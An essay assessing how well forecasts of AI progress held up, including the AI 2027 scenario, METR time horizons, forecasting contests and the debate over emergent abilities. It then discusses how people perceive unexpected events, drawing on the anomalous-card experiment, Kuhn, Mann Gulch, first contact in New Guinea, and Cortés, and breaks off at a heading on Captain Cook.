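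Accuracy varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85. Time horizons on coding tasks were either on schedule or growing at about two-thirds of the forecast pace, depending on which version of the group's graph is used, because one it published contained a mistake. The largest shortfall was in how much AI was speeding up AI research. The newsletter Second Thoughts calculated from the group's figures that this speedup was only 17 percent of what the scenario predicted, and objected that the 65 percent came mostly from things like data centres and benchmark scores. The objection is fair, since the whole scenario depends on research speeding up.

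By then, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, had already put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model. The change came more from a better model of how AI would speed up research than from new evidence. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought forward Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

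In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put events five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, their model had put the probability of this below 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. All the forecasters now think that an AI that can replace every human researcher at an AI company will probably arrive in 2027.

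Within a year, the same group, using careful models, moved its dates several years later and then most of the way back. The November revision relies mainly on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI would be adding only a little over 20 percent to the pace of progress, leaving much less acceleration to explain. The record supports the group's view that AI would become useful for research within a few years, which many experts doubted, but it does not justify confidence in any particular year.

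Forecasts for the end of 2026 can nearly be settled too:

- Cotra's median for the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was 24 hours, up from just under five. The best models now often finish day-long tasks, so this was about right or too low.
- Superforecasters, asked in early May about the longest task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, expected three to four hours by December. gentic.news' *Superforecasters predicted 3-4h AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached that level within the month.
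- Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff with little loss of speed. The AI Futures Project's new dates imply that this had not happened by November.

### Capability, money and politics

A common view is that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate what difference it will make. A contest about 2025 tested both halves. Most of the 421 entrants worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

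| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
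| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The contest's entrants forecast the benchmark scores well. Some had help, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the contest was open, and FrontierMath scores jumped from 2 to 24 percent. Entrants forecast only about half the true revenue of the three companies. Part of the error came from an outdated starting point, since the companies were together earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But many entrants also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19 billion.

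Cotra's own forecasts for 2025 went wrong in the same directions, slightly too high on most benchmarks and far too low on revenue. Revenue has therefore not lagged behind capability, contrary to what the common view implies. Forecasters consistently expected reactions from the public and governments too soon. The AI Futures Project considers its forecast of public concern its worst error, and its scenario also had China merging its AI companies into one national project by mid-2026. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* finds a similar error in an influential 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected secret algorithms to give American companies a lasting lead, whereas Chinese models were three to six months behind.

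Outside AI, forecasters have also been too optimistic about technologies that need factories and pipelines. In the persuasion tournament, superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. A company that sells software over the internet can multiply its customers within months, so AI revenue is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread through hospitals or building sites.

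### Experts and generalists

Specialists came closer than superforecasters on all four of the tournament's AI questions, giving what actually happened an average probability of 25 percent, compared with the superforecasters' 10 percent. On both climate questions, the superforecasters came closer. The specialists had expected faster progress in all six cases, and progress turned out to be fast in AI but slow in climate. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

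Part of the specialists' advantage on AI was that they followed the news. Early in the tournament, superforecasters put only a 5 percent chance on AI scoring above 55 percent on MATH in 2024. According to Steinhardt, many had missed Google's result, which had just raised the record to 50 percent. Generalists also rely on base rates. This caution works on most questions, because most of the dramatic events forecasters are asked about do not happen, but it produces a large error on the rare question where a leap occurs. On average, individual forecasters of both kinds in the tournament did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

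Expert surveys about the distant future are less reliable than experts' or forecasters' predictions for the next few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares large surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023. In one year, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The gap between the two dates is hard to justify, because machines that do every task better could soon do most jobs. In June 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* still did not expect artificial general intelligence until around 2050.

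People who extrapolated computing power have a mixed record over longer periods. They estimated how many operations a human brain performs each second and asked when computers would match it. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted 2010, which was much too early, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted the late 2020s. In 2020 Cotra estimated the computing needed to train a brain instead of running one, and got 2050. The AI Futures Project thinks the method has done surprisingly well compared with what most people believed at the time. That seems right, but the predicted dates span forty years, mostly because forecasters chose different brain-like quantities to count.

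Experts and superforecasters disagree less about how AI will score on benchmarks than about what those scores imply. In METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), both groups said which results would change their minds about whether AI would triple the pace of AI research. They agreed that scores above human level on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would change their views little, because they already expected such scores by 2027. AI passed that level before the end of 2025. If specialists had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts would have thought the tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters would still have had doubts.

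Combining forecasts reduces some of these errors. The tournament's median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's, because estimates that were too high offset others that were too low. Hypermind's 2022 forecast for MATH also combined many people's estimates, but almost all of them were too low, so there were few high estimates to offset them.

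## Are sudden AI abilities real or produced by the way they are measured?

Around 2020, AI developers began to notice that large language models could do things that smaller versions could not do at all. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, and argued that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

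A graph in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots scores on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication against the amount of computation used to train each model. For OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the score stays close to zero while computation grows by several factors of ten, then rises sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Google's LaMDA models follow a similar path, but their score rises sharply only at 68 billion parameters. Current models do such arithmetic easily, but the dispute about what the graph meant still matters for forecasting.

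Different models can gain the same ability at different sizes. On 14 tasks, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance although larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. A method can also succeed in a larger model after showing no progress in smaller ones. Even the largest GPT-3 scored no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its design or training method was to blame. Google later beat chance on the test with a much larger model of the same general design.

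### Thirty tokens in a row

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden rise often comes from the scoring. Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. Many tests use exact match, which gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, then for an answer of L tokens:

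exact-match score ≈ p^L

For an answer of 30 tokens, raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the score from 4 percent to 74 percent. The table follows a series of models, each of which makes half as many errors as the one before:

| Errors per token | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wrong tokens out of 30 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Answers entirely right | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 4% | 21% | 47% | 69% |

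The errors change gradually, but a researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the first two models could not do the task and that later ones quickly learned it. On a test of 100 questions, the second model would probably score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is only approximate, because a model's errors are not independent.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric produces sudden jumps, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When an answer counted only if it was entirely right, the familiar jump appeared for longer answers. When the same answers were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models got more answers entirely right than chance would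 explain.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that produced many of the claimed sudden abilities. Over 92 percent of those abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only if the model rates the correct option as most likely. This is weaker evidence if BIG-Bench uses those two metrics for most of its tasks anyway. The researchers also produced a jump on purpose, using image-recognition networks whose accuracy at reading handwritten digits rose smoothly with size. When they gave credit only for reading several digits correctly in a row, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

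Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains, and on six tasks they found that models gave the correct answer a higher probability well before their scores rose. Schaeffer went further, telling Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." Schaeffer's paper concludes only that some of the claimed abilities are mirages, which its tests support, and it does not rule out real ones.

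### What survives a change of metric

Some thresholds remain when researchers use smoother metrics. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same collection of text and compared each model's abilities with its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. On eight of twelve tasks, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. A small model trained on more text performed like a larger one with the same loss, so size made no difference by itself.

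For the exam questions, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous metrics and found the same threshold. One of these, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. The models' Brier scores improved before the threshold because the models became less confident in wrong answers, without getting better at finding right ones. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25 percent scores 0.75, and until the threshold the models did no better than that. A smoothly improving metric is therefore not always evidence of a growing ability. This weakens another of Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, in which LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

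Du and colleagues found that scores began to climb once the loss fell below 2.2, but they climbed gradually rather than jumping. They also did not repeat the analysis for the mathematics problems, where exact match is most likely to mislead. There is some evidence of sharper changes in very small models. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point. The choice of metric is unlikely to have produced all of these changes at once.

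Even when a jump comes from the choice of metric, that metric may be the one people care about. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that success is all or nothing in many practical settings. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. If a job requires 30 independent steps to be correct, and accuracy on each step rises from 90 to 99 percent, an employer will see the success rate for the whole job rise from about 4 to 74 percent.

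Such a change is easier to forecast when errors are known to be falling smoothly, but it is still difficult. A forecaster who expects 97 percent accuracy per step when the true figure is 99 is wrong by only two percentage points, but would predict a 40 percent success rate for the whole job when the actual rate is 74 percent.

### How a smooth total can hide jumps

The pretraining loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, so it could fall smoothly even if a model learned each skill suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this possibility into a theory with three assumptions:

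- A model's knowledge consists of separate pieces, such as a fact or a method of adding numbers. The model has either learned a piece or not. Michaud and colleagues call these pieces quanta.
- Models learn the most useful pieces first.
- The usefulness of the pieces follows a power law. The piece in position k on the list helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(1+α), where α is a positive constant.

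Suppose that every piece reduces the loss by the same amount whenever it is relevant. A model that has learned the first n pieces still makes the errors that all the later ones would have prevented. Adding up 1/k^(1+α) for every k above n gives approximately 1/(αn^α), so:

avoidable loss ∝ n^(−α)

If each piece takes up the same number of parameters, a model twice as large can hold twice as many. The loss then falls smoothly as models grow, even though each piece is learned all at once. More training text has a similar effect. A model needs a minimum number of examples to learn a piece, so rarer pieces require more text. If α is 0.4, learning twice as many pieces takes 2^1.4, or about 2.6, times as much text.

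Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial problem made of 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, a network has to work out whether the sum of three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones is odd or even, and some puzzles come up far more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the total loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had designed the data to fit their assumptions.

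The evidence from real language models is weaker. In Pythia, a family of open models, the loss on some tokens dropped suddenly at a certain model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues explain this by supposing that most predictions draw on many pieces. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small jumps can approximate any smooth curve. Some of the sudden drops could also be noise, since each size was trained only once.

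Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) develops a related theory in which networks learn many pieces gradually and in parallel, so that even a single skill would improve smoothly.

If the original theory is right, performance on a task will jump when the task depends on one piece, or on several close together on the list, and will improve steadily when the pieces are spread out. A forecaster could then predict when a skill will arrive by estimating how often it helps to predict the training text. This is hard for an ability no model has yet, because nobody knows which pieces it requires.

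### Predicting an ability before it appears

Researchers often train a "ladder" of small models and extend the trend in their results to the size they plan to build. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes several versions of this method. The method works well for the pretraining loss and less well for particular abilities. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed existing data and found that performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39 percent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

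Forecasts are more reliable when the training data stay the same. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss on the same data have similar abilities, even if their designs differ. But the relationship between loss and ability is not always predictable, and some abilities get worse for a while as the loss falls. A developer who changes the data may have to measure the relationship again.

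Much depends on whether the ability has begun to appear. If it has, researchers have forecast a large model's performance from models that used only a thousandth as much computation. Snell and colleagues took on the harder case, in which every available model is still guessing. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher loss than an ordinary model does, and the more examples it has seen, the earlier this happens. For D examples, they describe the loss at which a model starts to beat chance by:

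threshold = k·(log D)^a + C

They estimate k, a and C from small models. They then set D to the handful of examples a user might put in a prompt, which gives a prediction for models without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tried this with models of 3 billion parameters and checked the predictions against models of 7 and 13 billion. On exam questions, the method worked with 4.3 times less computation than the first successful model needed. The figure was 3.9 for school mathematics, 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 for common-sense questions. A developer that quadruples its training computation every year would get a year's warning from a factor of four and about five years' warning from a factor of a thousand.

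These were tests on abilities that larger models already had. Snell and colleagues also made one real forecast, for a difficult programming benchmark on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost nothing. They predicted that such models would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model had only 70 billion. The method needs a named task and examples of it, so it cannot be used to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

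### What each level of loss brought

In a 2026 blog post about its progress in pretraining, OpenAI listed the abilities that had appeared as its models' pretraining loss fell. It measures the loss on its own code and gives it as log-perplexity, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37 percent. The table adds this figure for each level:

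| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT) |
| about 0.91 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning, or working step by step (GPT-4) |
| about 0.76 | 47% | Breakthroughs on open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when the model at 0.76 began to solve one after another. The company writes that nobody could have known beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels. It expects more to appear at the next level but does not know what they will be.

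The list is good evidence that a small fall in loss can accompany a large change in ability. The quantisation model may explain why. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 for the Pythia models, and at that value a model must learn about 3.6 times as many pieces to cut its avoidable loss by 10 percent. OpenAI likewise expects each reduction in loss to matter more as the loss nears its lowest possible value, though nobody knows what that value is.

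The levels in the table are not exact thresholds, because each is the loss of a particular model that already had the ability. The ability may have begun to appear earlier. Wei and colleagues had already reported in 2022, before GPT-4, that working step by step helped Google's largest models with mathematics problems. Chain-of-thought reasoning also makes a model far more capable without reducing its pretraining loss, so the breakthroughs in mathematics may come from better reasoning as well as a better base model.

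Gradual progress can also have sudden results in mathematics. If a proof takes 300 steps, raising the reliability of each step from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the chance of a correct proof from 5 to 74 percent. Some progress was visible earlier, since AI had reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad in 2025. But someone who knew only the loss curve could not have predicted when a model would start to solve open problems.

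### A steady rise across thousands of work tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study first released in April, found no such surprises in ordinary office work. It compares two ways AI might take over tasks. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, they get a little better at tasks of every length.

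The researchers started from the US Department of Labor's list of work tasks and used GPT-4 to select those on which AI might save at least 10 percent of a worker's time. They collected 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks and gave each example to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager could use the answer without editing.

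About 60 percent of the answers passed, and the success rate depended little on how long a task would take a person. When a task took ten times as long, the rate fell from 60 percent to about 53 percent. If it had fallen as steeply as in METR's data, which come from software and research tasks, it would have dropped to about 34 percent. Newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

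The length of task that models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, compared with every seven months for METR's tasks. When length hardly matters, a small rise in the success rate brings much longer tasks up to the required level, so the shorter doubling time does not mean that AI was improving faster at office work. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the change in the success rate itself. For a task that models complete half the time, the MIT trend would raise the success rate to about 59 percent after a year, while METR's slope and seven-month doubling time would raise it to about 64 percent.

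The MIT findings and OpenAI's list are compatible because they concern different kinds of work. Small flaws don't stop a manager from using a memo the way a gap stops a mathematician from using a proof. The MIT tasks also supplied all the necessary information and limited answers to 700 words, which excludes long projects in which errors build up. The MIT data end in 2025, before OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026.

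The study also cannot rule out jumps on individual tasks. Suppose one task in ten went from certain failure to certain success while the others stayed the same. The average would rise by ten percentage points, which is close to the rise the study found. Each example went to only five models, so the researchers could not follow it closely from one model to the next. Their results are good evidence against sudden jumps on all tasks of a certain length at once. Someone whose job combines many different tasks would therefore probably have seen AI improve gradually, but a jump could still have surprised someone whose job depends on a single task.

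## What do people see when they lack a concept for what is happening?

People surprised by a sudden advance have to work out what it is before they can judge how far it departs from the trend, which is hard if it fits none of their categories. The best-known experiment on this problem used playing cards.

### Red spades and black hearts

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe five cards each, one at a time. Between one and four of the five had the wrong colour, such as a red six of spades or a black three of hearts. The students saw each card in flashes that began at 10 milliseconds and lengthened to one second, and after every flash they reported what they saw. Bruner and Postman counted a card as recognised once a student named it correctly twice in a row.

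On average, the students recognised ordinary cards at 28 milliseconds and trick cards, including but not limited to the red six of spades, at 114 milliseconds. By 350 milliseconds they had recognised every ordinary card, but at one second they still could not recognise about a tenth of the trick cards.

All but one of the students at some point saw a trick card as an ordinary one, calling a red six of spades either the six of spades or the six of hearts. When the card was a red spade or club, half saw a compromise between red and black. They reported purple or brown cards, black cards in red light, and one colour that was "lighter than black, blacker than red". The slightly muddy red paint might explain some of these answers, but only 15 percent of students saw odd colours on the ordinary red cards, where Bruner and Postman had used the same paint. Sixteen students at some stage could not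 tell what they were seeing. One, looking at a red spade for ten times as long as it took to recognise an ordinary card, said, "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like! My God!"

The time a student needed for a trick card depended heavily on what the student had already seen:

| Cards seen before | Time needed for a trick card (milliseconds) |
|---|---|
| None | 360 |
| Only ordinary cards | 420 |
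| One trick card | 230 |
| Two or three trick cards | 84 |

Practice with ordinary cards did not help students recognise trick cards, but seeing a single trick card did. The size of the effect is less certain. Every student had a first trick card and none had more than four, so if the reported figures were ordinary averages, the overall figure would have to be at least 190 milliseconds, not 114. FORRT's *On the Perception of Incongruity*, a page that tracks attempts to repeat the experiment, lists only one, by Horner and Tung in 2011. Horner and Tung thought their mixed results did not fit the idea that people resist seeing what they don't expect.

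Most of the students' mistakes were good guesses, so resistance isn't needed to explain them. Suppose a student believes that one card in 10,000 has the wrong colour, and gets a glimpse that is 100 times more likely to come from a red spade than from an ordinary card. The odds are still about 100 to 1 that the card is ordinary. After seeing one trick card, the student might think that one card in ten is a trick. The same glimpse would then make the odds about 11 to 1 that the card is a trick.

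The most stubborn mistakes are harder to explain this way. If every glimpse were fresh evidence, three glimpses would be enough to correct even the student who began by expecting no tricks. But one student called the black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. A heart looks rather like a spade, and Bruner and Postman thought that a guess tended to stick once something had partly confirmed it.

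### Planets, gases and rays

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Revolutions as Changes of World View* (1962), counts at least seventeen occasions between 1690 and 1781 on which astronomers recorded a star where Uranus must have been. In 1781 William Herschel, who had built a better telescope, noticed that the object looked too large for a star. He put off identifying it until he found that it was moving, then announced that he had found a new comet. Astronomers spent months trying to fit a comet's orbit to its path before Anders Lexell suggested that it was a planet.

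Herschel's discovery owed much to his telescope, so expectations are only part of the explanation. Astronomers also already had the concept of a planet. But people had known all the other planets since antiquity, and nobody had ever discovered one, so astronomers didn't think of a new planet as a possible explanation.

In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, another chapter of the same book, Kuhn argues that discovering a new kind of thing means recognising both that it exists and what it is. If scientists already have the right category, they can do both at once. Otherwise discovery takes time and has no exact date. Joseph Priestley collected oxygen in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided that it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance that chemists believed was released when things burned. Antoine Lavoisier first thought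 it was unusually pure air, but by 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas.

A standard test had misled them both. To judge the quality of air, chemists mixed two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measured what was left. Good air left about one volume and bad air left more. Oxygen also left about one volume, so it passed as good air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained. With the usual proportions, the test could identify air that was worse than normal but not a gas that was much better.

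X-rays show how a discovery can shock people even when no theory rules it out. On 8 November 1895, the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen noticed that a chemically coated screen glowed whenever he switched on a shielded cathode-ray tube some distance away. At least one other researcher had seen such a glow without recognising its significance. In seven weeks of tests, Röntgen found that the cause travelled in straight lines from the tube, cast shadows and could not be deflected by magnets, so it was not cathode rays. When he announced the result, Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist, at first called it an elaborate hoax. Physicists already accepted several kinds of invisible radiation, so another should have been easy to accept. Kuhn suggests that it was not because laboratories across Europe used similar tubes. Many must have been producing X-rays for years without knowing it, and researchers would have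 to repeat some of their old experiments.

Kuhn did not claim that the card experiment proved anything about science. The psychologists knew which card they were showing and could tell the student afterwards, whereas nobody could tell Herschel what he was looking at.

### The fire at Mann Gulch

Röntgen had seven weeks to work out what he had seen, but the group studied in *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) had a few minutes. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, uses "sensemaking" to mean how people arrive at a shared account of what is going on. It comes before decision-making, because people can't decide what to do until they have some idea of what they are facing.

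On 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute in, landed near Mann Gulch in Montana and joined a ranger already there. They expected what they called a 10:00 fire, one they could surround by ten the next morning. The flames looked intense, but the foreman, Wagner Dodge, had stopped for supper and one of the men was taking photographs, so the others concluded that the fire could not be very serious.

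As they walked towards the river, only Dodge saw that the fire had crossed the gulch and was coming at them from 200 yards ahead. He turned the men round, led them up a steep slope and told them to drop their tools. The flames were soon 30 feet high and moving at about 600 feet a minute. Dodge then lit a second fire in the grass in front of the men and told them to lie down in the ashes, where the main fire would have nothing to burn. No one joined him. Dodge survived in the burnt patch, two others escaped over the ridge, and the other thirteen men died.

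To the crew, it looked as if Dodge had set fire to their only way out. Weick argues that they lost both their understanding of the situation and the means to regain it. They had spread out along the hillside, many hardly knew each other, and smoke and noise kept them from comparing impressions. The order to drop their tools also made them feel less like a crew with a leader and more like individuals running for their lives.

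This account is plausible, but much of it concerns what men who died were thinking. Weick relied on a book by Norman Maclean, who began collecting documents 27 years after the fire. When Maclean took the two surviving crewmen back to the gulch, they remembered what happened after they reached safety better than what came before. A simpler explanation is that the men had never heard of an escape fire and Dodge had no time to explain it. The Forest Service later taught firefighters the technique, and someone who has learned it can recognise at once what a foreman lighting such a fire is doing.

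### Five common responses

When an event fits none of their expectations, people tend to do one or more of these things:

- Force it into a known category, as Herschel did when he announced a comet.
- Call it an error or a fraud, as Kelvin did with X-rays.
- Give it a supernatural cause. In the 1930s, many people in the highlands of New Guinea took Australian gold prospectors for spirits.
- Suspend judgement. When Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the first evidence of nuclear fission, their chemical tests pointed to barium, an element far lighter than uranium. They wrote that as chemists they ought to accept this, but that it contradicted all previous nuclear physics and a series of strange accidents might have misled them.
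- Build a new concept by testing, as Röntgen did.

Herschel suspended judgement, chose the wrong category and went on observing, all within a few months. A supernatural explanation can also use a known category, if spirits are an ordinary part of someone's world. Disbelief is often reasonable, since most reports of astonishing new rays are wrong. Kelvin's mistake did little harm because others could repeat Röntgen's experiment, and Kelvin soon changed his mind.

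### Strangers in the New Guinea highlands

Meetings between peoples who did not know of each other's existence are a harder test of these ideas, because far more was at stake than identifying a card. In 1930 the Australian prospectors Michael Leahy and Michael Dwyer walked into the New Guinea highlands and found valleys where about a million people lived. The highlanders knew as little about the outside world. One of them, Gerigl Gande, recalled in the 1980s, "We thought no one existed apart from ourselves and our enemies," according to World Rainforest Movement's *First Contact in Papua New Guinea*.

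Fifty years after the meeting, the film-makers Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson interviewed highlanders who remembered it. *Points Unknown* (Roberts, 2000) reprints part of their account. Many people had thought the strangers were dead relatives or beings from the sky, and some of what they saw fitted these explanations. The strangers came from the east, where many highlanders believed the dead lived, and at night they carried lanterns that looked like pieces of the moon. Crowds ran away when Dwyer took out his false teeth.

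But the highlanders also checked whether the strangers ate, slept and defecated. Kirupano Eza'e remembered people doubting the last of these, because the strangers' clothes covered them so completely. One man hid and watched them go to their latrine, and after they had left, others went to inspect it. They concluded that the strangers' skin might be different but their excrement smelt just as bad as anyone's. This was a good experiment because it was safe and could have come out either way.

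Other groups didn't dare to experiment. Later in the 1930s, a colonial patrol pressed gifts on the Etoro people, who believed that accepting them would bring the worlds of spirits and humans together and destroy everything. Farther along the route, villagers found axes and cloth hanging in their huts and left them untouched. A belief like this is hard to correct, because it makes the obvious test seem too dangerous. The patrol soon shot an Etoro man dead, which made the Etoro more certain of their view of the visitors.

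Some highlanders seem to have reached no conclusion. O'Reilly's *The Last First Contact* quotes one who wondered whether the white man had come from the ground, the sky or the water. Near Mount Hagen in 1933, people shouted war cries and snatched goods from the prospectors' carriers, so they can hardly have thought the party too sacred to rob. The Australians opened fire and killed three of them. Nobody in the crowd knew what a gun was, and Ndika Nikints, who was there, remembered thinking that lightning was eating people.

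The bewilderment was real, at least in New Guinea. The speakers' memories were half a century old and imperfect, and by then they knew who the strangers had really been, but they were describing their own confusion. Leahy also filmed some of the encounters, and the National Film and Sound Archive's *First Contact* describes highlanders in them as fearful, with many running away.

### Did the Mexica take Cortés for a god?

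The evidence from Mexico is much weaker. In the familiar story, the Mexica (the Aztecs of Tenochtitlan) believed that the god Quetzalcoatl had left for the east and promised to return in a certain year. Hernando Cortés landed in that year, 1519, and the emperor Moctezuma, too awed to resist, let him in.

Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003) argues that the story of the Mexica mistaking Cortés for the returning god Quetzalcoatl was invented after the conquest. Cortés's own letters, the only surviving account that an eyewitness certainly wrote during the conquest, never mention anyone taking him for a god. His chaplain, Francisco López de Gómara, who had never been to the Americas, was one of the first to put the idea in print, in 1552. No known source from before the conquest contains a prophecy of Quetzalcoatl's return. Parts of the story appear separately in later documents,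 and they come together only in the 1560s, in a history that the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with indigenous assistants. Even that history weakens the supposed match between the year Cortés arrived and the year the god was due to return, because in it the Mexica also take an earlier Spanish captain, who landed in 1518, for Quetzalcoatl.

The conquerors had an obvious reason to like the story, and Sahagún's assistants had a different one. They were sons and grandsons of the Mexica elite, including the priests whose job had been to foresee such things. Saying that their families had read the omens and despaired was less shameful than saying that nobody had foreseen the Spaniards' arrival. The old men they interviewed had probably fought in the war but would not have known what Moctezuma said in private, and his closest advisers were dead.

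Local people apparently did call the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spanish translated as "god", and this supports the old story. Townsend replies that the word had a wider meaning, which included powerful beings, demons and people who impersonated gods in ceremonies. The Spaniards seem to have understood this. Cortés once sent an ugly, lame, one-eyed old musketeer to frighten a town's enemies, and passed him off as a *teotl*. The Mexica usually identified people by their city or role, and the newcomers had neither, so the Mexica needed another word for them.

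Townsend's case against the prophecy is strong. We know much less about what indigenous people thought in the first weeks, because no indigenous account survives from the 1520s or 1530s. Some may well have suspected that the Spaniards had unusual powers. But the victors' reports of awe are weak evidence that people felt it, and so are reports from the grandchildren of the defeated if they excuse the defeat.

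### Captain Cook and the god Lono

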